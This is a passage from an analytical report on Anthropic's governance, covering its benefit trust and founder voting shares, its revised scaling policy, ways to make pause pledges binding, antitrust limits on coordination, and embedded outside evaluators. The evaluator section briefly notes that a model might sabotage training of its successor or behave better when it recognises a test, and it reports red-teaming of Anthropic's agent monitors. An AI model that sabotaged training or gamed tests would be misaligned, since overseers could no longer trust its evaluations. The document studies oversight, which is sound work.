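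Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about the dangers they might have to judge. Kingston thought in mid-2026 that the trust had expertise in foreign policy and economic disruption but much less in loss of control. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Neither Bernanke nor Stubbs has worked on alignment, although Bernanke endorsed a well-known book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and Stubbs can read a technical report. They would probably depend on others to tell them whether a worrying test result was a real warning or a fault in the test. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, describes the arrangement as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

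### Who wins a vote

The listing gave the seven founders a special share, called Class F, which they hold through a company they own together. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder business, which includes electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Ordinary investors bought Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never carry more than 49.9% of the votes. Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have almost no votes.

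The founders' percentage does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together, the seven founders' shares come to roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and will still have 50.1% afterwards.

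But it takes a majority of the founders, four of the seven, to decide how to use the Class F share. If no majority forms, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide when the founders are deadlocked. As founders leave, fewer people are needed for a majority. With three left, two of them could control 50.1% of the vote. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

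| Decision | Who votes | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the seven directors | The trust | The trust, unless a dispute goes to the employees |
| The other three directors | Founders 50.1%, Class A 49.9% | The founders, if a majority of them agree |
| A general shareholder proposal | Founders 50.1%, Class A 49.9% | The founders, if a majority of them agree |
| A board decision with all seats filled | Seven directors | The trust's four appointees, if all of them agree |
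| A board decision with one trust seat empty | Six directors | The side the chief executive is on, if they split 3–3 |

The last row comes from the charter as it stood shortly before the listing, under which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. This makes the empty seat important, because four trust appointees can outvote the rest of the board, while three can only tie and leave the decision to Amodei.

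### When employees decide

The trust cannot always decide who fills its board seats. A disputed nominee can go to a vote of Anthropic's employees, who hold a fifth kind of share, Class E. These shares have no economic value and carry a vote on only a few matters. The founders do not receive them. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

This resembles what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when employees defeated the board by threatening to leave, except that Anthropic's employees could vote instead. The trust also has a little protection, because the founders cannot reject a nominee without employees' support.

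How employees would vote is hard to predict. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they can judge a technical warning better than most shareholders. But they also own stock, and a nominee who promised to hold back the company's best model might cost each of them a lot of money. They hear from the founders all the time, and most have probably never spoken to a trustee. If the trust had said little in public before the dispute, employees would have to choose between leaders they know and an unfamiliar nominee picked by unfamiliar trustees.

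### How to change or end the trust

The trustees can change the trust's terms with the shareholders' agreement. Before the trust gained its board majority, the directors' agreement was also enough. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also amend the terms without the trustees' consent, a power Morley and colleagues call "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The required supermajority grows over time, on the reasoning that the commitment should become firmer as the technology becomes more powerful.

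Opinions differ on whether the failsafe is a defect. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay that predates the listing, objects that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. According to Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter, who worry about guardians that do too much, see the failsafe as an advantage over OpenAI's structure because investors can terminate a trust that goes badly wrong. Both views can be right, because investors can use the same failsafe against reckless trustees and against trustees who are costing them money for a good reason. The effect depends largely on how many votes the failsafe requires.

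The founders' new share could greatly affect who can end the trust. Suppose that ending it takes three-quarters of all votes and that the Class F share counts. Outside shareholders, with at most 49.9%, could not end the trust without the founders, and the founders would need about half of the Class A votes to end it themselves. If only Class A votes counted, the founders' 50.1% would not protect the trust, and a group of large funds might be able to end it over the founders' objections.

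Public documents establish the broad structure: the trust's four seats, the founders' 50.1% and the directors' duties. Under the charter, nobody can convert the trust's share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. But loops found no provision in the charter for overriding the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public in early October 2026, and neither was a separate Voting Agreement, to which the trust is apparently a party and which might limit whom it can appoint. One would look in these two documents for the size of the supermajority, the votes that count towards it and the grounds for removing a trustee. Loops called on Anthropic to publish both, and it is difficult to think of a good reason not to, since the public has a strong interest in knowing who controls the company's most powerful models.

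### Can the trust block a decision?

Accounts of the trust's direct powers conflict. The Wall Street Journal reported, four days before the prospectus came out, that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed rules (in German translation as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026)). Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, found that the prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts may be true if the blocking power covers only a few structural matters, such as the conversion of the trust's own share, or if the trust exercises it through the directors. The prospectus is the better guide to whether the trust could block the release of a model, because it is the later document and the company is legally liable for its contents.

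The trust does have a right to advance notice of certain actions, and Loops gives two examples, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to their directors before the company acts. Launching a new Claude model to customers probably would not count as a "transfer", since Anthropic keeps the model and sells access to it. The trustees may have a firmer right to notice of a sale of the company than of the release of a dangerous product.

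### Holding back a dangerous model

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in ten days. The trustees learn that in one test the model found a way to shut down a regional power grid, and they want the release postponed until outside experts have repeated the test. Dario Amodei thinks the safeguards are good enough.

The trustees first have to get the facts. They can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data or when answering would take clearly unreasonable effort. A request for one model's test results should easily fall within these limits. Getting the results might take a day or two, assuming the trustees know which test to ask about.

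They can then advise Amodei to wait, and he can decline. Their next step is to call the directors they appointed. If all four seats are filled and all four directors agree, the board can meet by video call within a few days and vote 4–3 to postpone the release before the deadline. But the order would come from the board, and if one of the four disagreed, the vote to postpone could fail 3–4. If one of the four seats were empty, the other three voting together would tie the vote 3–3, and Amodei could break the tie in favour of release.

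The process is much slower if some of the trust's own directors side with Amodei. If two of the four do, removing them isn't enough, because the trust's two remaining directors would be outnumbered by the three others. The trustees would also need two replacements willing to join the board of an enormous company during a public dispute, and those people will want lawyers, insurance and a few days with the test results. This would probably take one to three weeks if the trustees had already found candidates and nobody disputed them. Without candidates it could take months. Kreps's seat had been empty for four and a half months when loops wrote about it. An employee vote would add more time. In each case, the model would be on sale before the new directors joined the board.

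Even then, the trustees could not tell the new directors what to do. Directors owe their duties to the company and must make up their own minds, so they might read the same test results and agree with Amodei. If they agree with the trustees, they can have the model withdrawn, though this would not undo an attack that had already happened. Withdrawal is possible because Anthropic's customers use Claude through servers instead of downloading it.

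This probably understates the trust's influence in practice. A director who knows that the trustees can replace her has a reason to listen to them, and Amodei would presumably rather wait a month than defend himself before a hostile board. The trustees could strengthen this effect with little effort by filling vacancies at once, keeping two or three vetted candidates in reserve and asking their directors in advance what test result would make them vote for a delay. They could also press the board to adopt a standing rule that the company won't release a frontier model while a majority of trustees objects in writing, at least for 30 days. Frazier has seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board about a release, so such a rule would fill a gap. It would also turn part of the trust's appointment power into authority to stop a release, without changing the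 trust.

The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. They could warn of a problem sooner than the trustees, because they see more. But unless the board has delegated more power to them, they would need at least two more votes to hold a model back.

### What the law lets directors do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

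This gives a cautious director legal cover. At an ordinary Delaware company, she would have to justify an expensive delay as good for shareholders in the long run, perhaps because a disaster would ruin the brand. At Anthropic, she can argue that the model's danger to the public outweighs the lost revenue. But unlike OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety questions, the law equally protects a director who votes for release.

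Courts give directors wide discretion in striking the balance. Under the Delaware statute, a decision stands if the directors informed themselves, had no conflicting interest and did not decide something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board that read the test results and released the model anyway would usually meet this standard. The standard is stricter about process than about outcome, which gives directors at least some reason to ask for the results.

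Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that reporters expected before the listing, 2% of Anthropic would be worth $30 billion, so the listing greatly reduced the stake needed to sue. A wealthy individual or a campaign group could now buy $2 million of shares and sue, although they would still face the lenient test above. The trust probably could not sue, because it owns one share with no economic value, but it can replace the directors.

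Members of the public cannot sue over the balance, even though the company's stated purpose is to benefit humanity. The statute provides that directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. The limit exists because otherwise any of the eight billion people who stand to gain from safe AI could challenge any decision, including a decision to delay a useful medical model. Someone injured by a model may still have an ordinary claim for the injury, but only after the harm has occurred.

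The rules for the trust have a similar gap. It is a purpose trust, so it exists to pursue a goal and has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can enforce it, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The people entitled to sue the trustees are therefore mostly those whom the trustees might need to restrain. Someone with standing would probably object if the trustees were too aggressive, but those same people might be content if the trustees failed to act in a crisis. State attorneys general were able to impose conditions on OpenAI because it held charitable assets, whereas Anthropic began as a business.

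### What the listing changes

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The case for giving them some is that public shareholders might otherwise punish caution. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explained that an even split among the seven founders left each with a modest stake. Without extra votes for the founders, fund managers who had never thought about AI risk could have elected three directors to push for faster releases. The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI to start a more safety-minded company, and the Class F share lets them postpone a product without fear of losing a shareholder vote.

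The case against is that the same share also protects them when they are wrong. Popular AI warns that a small group's judgments about safety and access may shape Claude for years. The founders also have a personal stake. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, each founder's shares would be worth roughly $20 billion, and about $4 billion would remain after giving away 80%. They would also be judging their own life's work. Under the charter of October 2026, Dario Amodei both runs the company and breaks tied board votes.

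The shield argument seems right about outside shareholders. It shows that the founders could slow down, but gives little evidence about whether they would, which its supporters also need to show. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out pacing by Anthropic alone, apart from embedded evaluators, and the company had already weakened its commitment to pause. Founder control would therefore help the cause of caution most if the founders changed their minds, or if the rest of the industry agreed to slow down and Anthropic's shareholders objected. But if the trustees want a delay and the founders oppose it, the founders' new votes work against caution.

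Anthropic also faces pressure that doesn't depend on votes. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The contracts also cap Amazon's stake at 12%, so neither partner can take over the company, but a delay that cut revenue for several months might still put some of Google's funding at risk. Anthropic also has staff and partners much like those who defeated OpenAI's board. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's public benefit purpose.

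The listing does help outsiders see what the trust does. A listed American company must normally disclose within four business days that a director has left or joined the board. If the trustees removed two directors over a dangerous model, the public would know within a week, and people would be paying attention if the trustees explained why.

Because the independent trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq also treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from some rules about independent committees. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL, reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the nominations and governance committee, which would otherwise have only independent members.

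The balance will shift again when the founders leave. Once their share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, so that a hostile investor cannot replace them all at one meeting. The trust's share does not expire. If someone with no commitment to the mission ever acquired it, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Over a few decades the trustees may well become the most powerful people in the company, but Anthropic's founders expect the dangerous period to come much sooner.

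### Companies without such a body

DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, tried to get something similar and failed. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy, including a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. They argued that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year and kept ethical oversight with a council made up mostly of its own executives. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

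DeepMind's founders sought independence from Google when Google already owned the company. Google had little to gain by agreeing, and the founders had little to bargain with except their own departure. Anthropic created its trust in 2023, when it was much smaller and investors were eager to buy in, and anyone who bought shares later had to accept the trust. Advocates of caution who want a body like this at a new company should therefore ask for it before the large investors arrive.

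Meta and xAI each depend on one person. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX, where Elon Musk's shares also carry extra votes. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status in 2024 without telling the public. It had no trustees or charity that could block the change. Musk or Zuckerberg could have a model he considered too dangerous withdrawn the same afternoon, much faster than Anthropic's trustees could replace a single director, but his board would have no practical way to overrule him if he decided that a model was safe.

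## Promises to pause and what would make them binding

A company can also limit its own choices by promising in advance to stop if its models become too dangerous. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and dropped the central part of it in February 2026. The policy is a safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards.

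### The original design

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a set of if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. If it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, it had to pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

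Suppose tests show that a new model can guide a chemistry graduate through making a nerve agent. Anthropic would have to delay selling access until it had filters that catch such requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

This design helps because the company makes the hard decision early, before a finished model and a launch date make it harder to be cautious. It also gives engineers who want to launch a reason to help finish the filters. Anthropic (2026) credits this pressure for the filters it developed to meet its level 3 standard, which it activated in May 2025. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy.

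Anthropic's promise to pause was most precise for the levels where the safeguards were feasible. Anthropic left level 4 and above, where a pause was most likely, largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details later.

Anthropic also revised the policy several times before 2026. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, after its latest round had run three days late. It said the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. While these changes loosened the policy, Anthropic also added thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.

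### The old and new texts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Anthropic must have them, whatever rivals do | Anthropic's own plans, plus separate recommendations for the whole industry |
| If adequate safeguards are missing | Pause | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
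| Standard for future models | Lists of required controls, largely unwritten for the higher levels | A "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Future safety work | Requirements attached to each level | Public goals, which Anthropic grades but does not treat as hard commitments |
| Reports | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
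| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | A published review, if a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information |

The main change is in the second row. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. The policy does not require delay when Anthropic has several close rivals and at least one of them is careless, which is roughly what people mean by a race. A clarification in April 2026 noted that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but any company is free to do that.

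Version 3.0 defines a model as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and that Google DeepMind had just credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Given DeepMind's progress, Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that nobody else was close. Crossing such a threshold without the required safeguards would have meant a pause under the old policy, but under the new one it mostly means more reporting and review.

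The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This is closer to a veto than most of the trustees' other powers. However, they would be approving a report, which need not coincide with a model's launch, and someone at the company presumably decides whether the argument about rivals is important enough to require their approval. The board can also rewrite the whole policy after merely consulting the trust. Version 3.2 of the policy, from April, strengthened the trustees' position by letting them request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

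### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful companies will set the pace of development. It gave three other reasons for changing the policy when it did.

1. The thresholds turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
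2. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
3. A single company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Blurry thresholds are a weak reason to abandon a pause, because a company can treat an unclear result as if the threshold had been crossed, as Anthropic did with its biology safeguards. The impossibility of the higher safeguards is a better reason to rewrite the policy, but a pause was meant for the case where those safeguards did not exist. The decision to abandon the pause therefore depends almost entirely on the argument about rivals. That argument is sound but limited. Anthropic acknowledged that the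 situation it feared had not yet arisen, so nobody has tested how a pause by Anthropic would affect other companies.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek story, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens, and they ignore him when he begs them to untie him. Under Anthropic's old policy, nobody outside the company could refuse in this way. Anthropic had set the restrictions itself, and its own board could agree to lift them.

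### The critics and Anthropic's defence

Critics mostly object to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead when it would be dangerous. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers aspirational goals. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that in 2023. This seems right. Employees, customers and legislators may have relied on the pledge, and they would have learned much less from a pledge that depended on rivals also pausing.

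In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf complains that Anthropic's policy always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing chatbots, such as fraud and ordinary errors. In her view, restoring the pause clause would not fix much.

The broadest attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

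The signatories include Oliver Hart, the economist behind the theory of amoral drift, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, signed too. The list is good evidence that many different people distrust Anthropic's safety branding, but not that they agree on pausing. "Weakened" is an accurate description of the February revision, but "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the revision in a long public post that explained its reasons.

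Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, when a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its scaling policy, which City AM said set out when to slow development. By then the policy required a delay only in the two situations above.

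Amodei gives a fuller defence in his November essay, published twelve days after the statement. He relies on the "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks recruits who join because of one of these practices to say so to the companies they turned down. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

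Amodei concedes in a footnote that this influence works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, emphasizes this point because it means Anthropic could slow down and still influence others. The concession weakens the argument for dropping the pledge, but how much depends on how far behind Anthropic would fall. A company two months behind probably keeps most of its influence, while one two years behind may not.

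### What Anthropic did voluntarily in November

Along with the essay, Amodei announced several measures that Anthropic had taken without any law requiring them:

- Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
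- It moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident forced the training delay. This makes it better evidence of restraint than a delay after a scandal would be. If rivals are about three months behind, a six-week delay is nearly half of the lead.

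Anthropic can withdraw every one of these measures at will. It alone decides when the filters are good enough to end the release pause, and it can skip the 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment, after the next model. The staff moves are harder to reverse, since people build new teams and may not want to return. Anthropic can cancel the rest of the training delay, but it can't recover the weeks already passed. Amodei writes that he hopes to formalise these steps over time. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could at least notice if the company dropped a measure without announcing it, and a White House accord encourages other companies to accept such evaluators too.

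### Twelve frameworks compared

Most other companies have promised less than Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management, backed each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

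They also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54% overall.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice from any company |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest for governance, which covers who decides, who can challenge decisions, internal audit and board oversight. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as a pause, and leave unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Stelling and colleagues conclude that independent oversight is largely absent. A board-level body with a defined right to stop something,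 like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is therefore unusual.

The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. The comparison also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% applies to an earlier version. But AI companies have the least excuse for a low score on governance, because banks and airlines worked out long ago how to appoint a risk officer.

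### Four ways to harden a promise

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and finds that voluntary commitments by frontier companies have the weakest institutional design. Under the definition Rost uses, accountability requires that somebody can see what a company does, make it justify itself and impose consequences. Anthropic's policy now provides a fair amount of information and some outside questioning, but no consequences. There are at least four ways to add them.

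Anthropic could sign its pledge as a contract with an outside party, such as a university or a charity, which could then sue if Anthropic broke it. Courts usually award compensation for a broken contract, but a university loses nothing measurable when a company trains a model too early. The contract should therefore set a sum in advance or allow a court to order Anthropic to stop. Anthropic's simplest way out would be to get the other party to agree to drop the clause, which would be easier if that party needed Anthropic's money. California's memorandum with OpenAI avoids much of this problem, because the other party is the state attorney general and neither side can end it alone.

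A company could write its promise to pause into a clause of its charter, which is its founding legal document. A board that violates the charter acts unlawfully, so shareholders could ask a Delaware court to block a training run that broke the promise, though the public could not sue to enforce it. The company could remove the clause by amending the charter, which normally requires the approval of the board and a majority of shareholder votes. At Anthropic, the founders can supply 50.1% of those votes. The clause would be much stronger if any amendment also needed the trust's consent, given through its single share. It would also have to cover mergers and subsidiaries, or the company could move its training to a business that the clause doesn't bind.

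A statute can penalise companies for breaking their published policies. California already has such a law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The state enforces it, so no private plaintiff is needed. But $1 million is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value at its listing, and a fine does not force a company to pause. A company can also avoid the fine by rewriting its policy before doing something the policy forbids. Such a law may even discourage clear promises, since it is impossible to prove a violation of a policy that only says what the company "may consider".

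**A company can pledge to slow down once its rivals make the same pledge.** Crowdfunding websites work similarly, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. In the example with companies A and B, the pledge protects A from slowing alone, but each company can still gain by racing in secret once both have joined. If the pledge is only a public statement, nobody can enforce it, and the others can respond to a breach only by racing again. If the companies sign it as a contract, they can sue each other over breaches, and as rivals they have a reason to watch for them.

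A conditional pledge is also easy to escape if the company decides whether the condition holds. Anthropic's two delay clauses require "clear evidence" or "strong evidence" about competitors, and Anthropic judges the evidence. A single holdout can also keep the pledge from taking effect, so it might be better to activate it when, for example, four of the five leading companies have joined. Stelling and colleagues also warn that if companies measure risk relative to competitors, as several do, everyone's standards can slip together.

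### A sample clause

A company could combine a contract with a protected amendment rule:

> After training a frontier model, the Company will not begin training a more capable one, or use the model for AI research, until the Verifier certifies either that the model is below the Threshold or that the Company's security meets the Standard. The Verifier will decide within 21 days of receiving full access. For each day of breach, the Escrow Agent will pay a public research fund $60 million from the Company's deposit. The Company may not amend this clause without the Trustees' consent.

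The pause starts when training ends, which is much easier to observe than a dangerous capability. The company has to wait unless somebody shows that the model is safe enough, so an ambiguous biology test or a disputed estimate of research speed prolongs the wait. Anthropic's original design, by contrast, required a pause only after a finding that the model had crossed a threshold.

The verifier could meet the standards that Anthropic's policy already sets for outside reviewers, who must have experience with dangerous capabilities, have no financial interest in the company and not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. The 21 days start only when the verifier has full access, because otherwise the company could use up the time by handing over documents slowly. The penalty goes to a fund in which the verifier has no stake, so the verifier doesn't profit from finding a breach.

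How large the penalty must be depends on what the company gains by cheating. Suppose each day of early training is worth $25 million to the company, and the verifier would catch half of all breaches. The penalty must then exceed $50 million a day. At $60 million a day, a six-week breach would gain the company $1.05 billion and cost it an expected $1.26 billion, half of the full $2.52 billion penalty. But if each day were worth $100 million, the company would still profit from cheating and paying the penalty when caught.

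A deposit of $3 billion would also run out after 50 days, after which the company could break its promise for free. The contract should therefore let the other party ask a court to order the company to stop. American courts often refuse to enforce payments designed to punish rather than compensate, so a company that regretted the deal might get its deposit back. The clause also would not bind rivals unless they signed it too, which would create a different problem.

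### When slowing down together is illegal

If five bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, the price of bread goes up. Competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally treat a plain agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, even without proof that it did any harm. Companies face fines of up to $100 million, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

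An agreement among AI companies to release nothing new before March would look a lot like the bakers' agreement. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the companies could charge more for their old ones. The companies would argue that they were protecting the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. The court held that antitrust law does not allow the defence that competition itself is dangerous. A narrower agreement, such as a shared standard for testing models, would have a better chance, because courts weigh its benefits against its harm to competition.

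A company may slow down on its own, and may notice that its rivals have done the same, but announcing "we will slow down if you do" carries more antitrust risk. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to collude on prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. Coordination on prices is a clearer case than coordination on safety, and a regulator may well leave a sincere safety pledge alone, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise against testing this. This is a problem for conditional pledges, which work best when they are explicit.

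The government support that Amodei wants for coordination could take weaker or stronger forms. The Justice Department can state in a letter that it does not intend to challenge a proposed agreement. This is quick, but the department could change its mind, and customers and state attorneys general could still sue. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies in a government-supervised voluntary agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It is doubtful that the Act could cover an agreement to produce less, because Congress passed it to increase production. Congress could settle the question by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law. It could require that officials attend the meetings and that the terms be published, and it could set the exemption to expire after a few years.

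An American antitrust exemption would not protect companies in Europe, where those that misjudge the law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. It also would not require any company to join an agreement. The cleaner solution is for a government to impose the same limit on every company, because companies that obey an order have not made an agreement with each other. American law already allows companies to lobby together for such an order.

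## Outside evaluators placed inside the companies

Nobody can enforce a company's promise to slow down without knowing whether the company has kept it. This is why, in September 2026, Amodei put embedded evaluators first among his three steps and called them the key to verifying any commitment to pacing. Outsiders have since started work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations. The evaluators can see a lot and publish some of it, but they cannot stop a training run or a release.

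### Why testing a finished model is too late

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

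The Hugging Face attack supports the first two reasons. It began in an unmonitored test of unreleased models, so even a perfect examination of the finished product would have missed the problem.

Shorter visits had already produced useful findings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had a staff member spend three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. That person found several new weaknesses, according to METR, and a similar exercise at OpenAI in the autumn found more.

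### What Anthropic agreed to

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, in Ukrainian). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

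METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic gave up any right to veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face. METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, only free use of the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR can afford this because donors and other backers committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August. Anthropic does pay Accenture, even though it thinks pooled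 or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. A consulting firm that hopes for more work from a client has a reason to go easy on it.

### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

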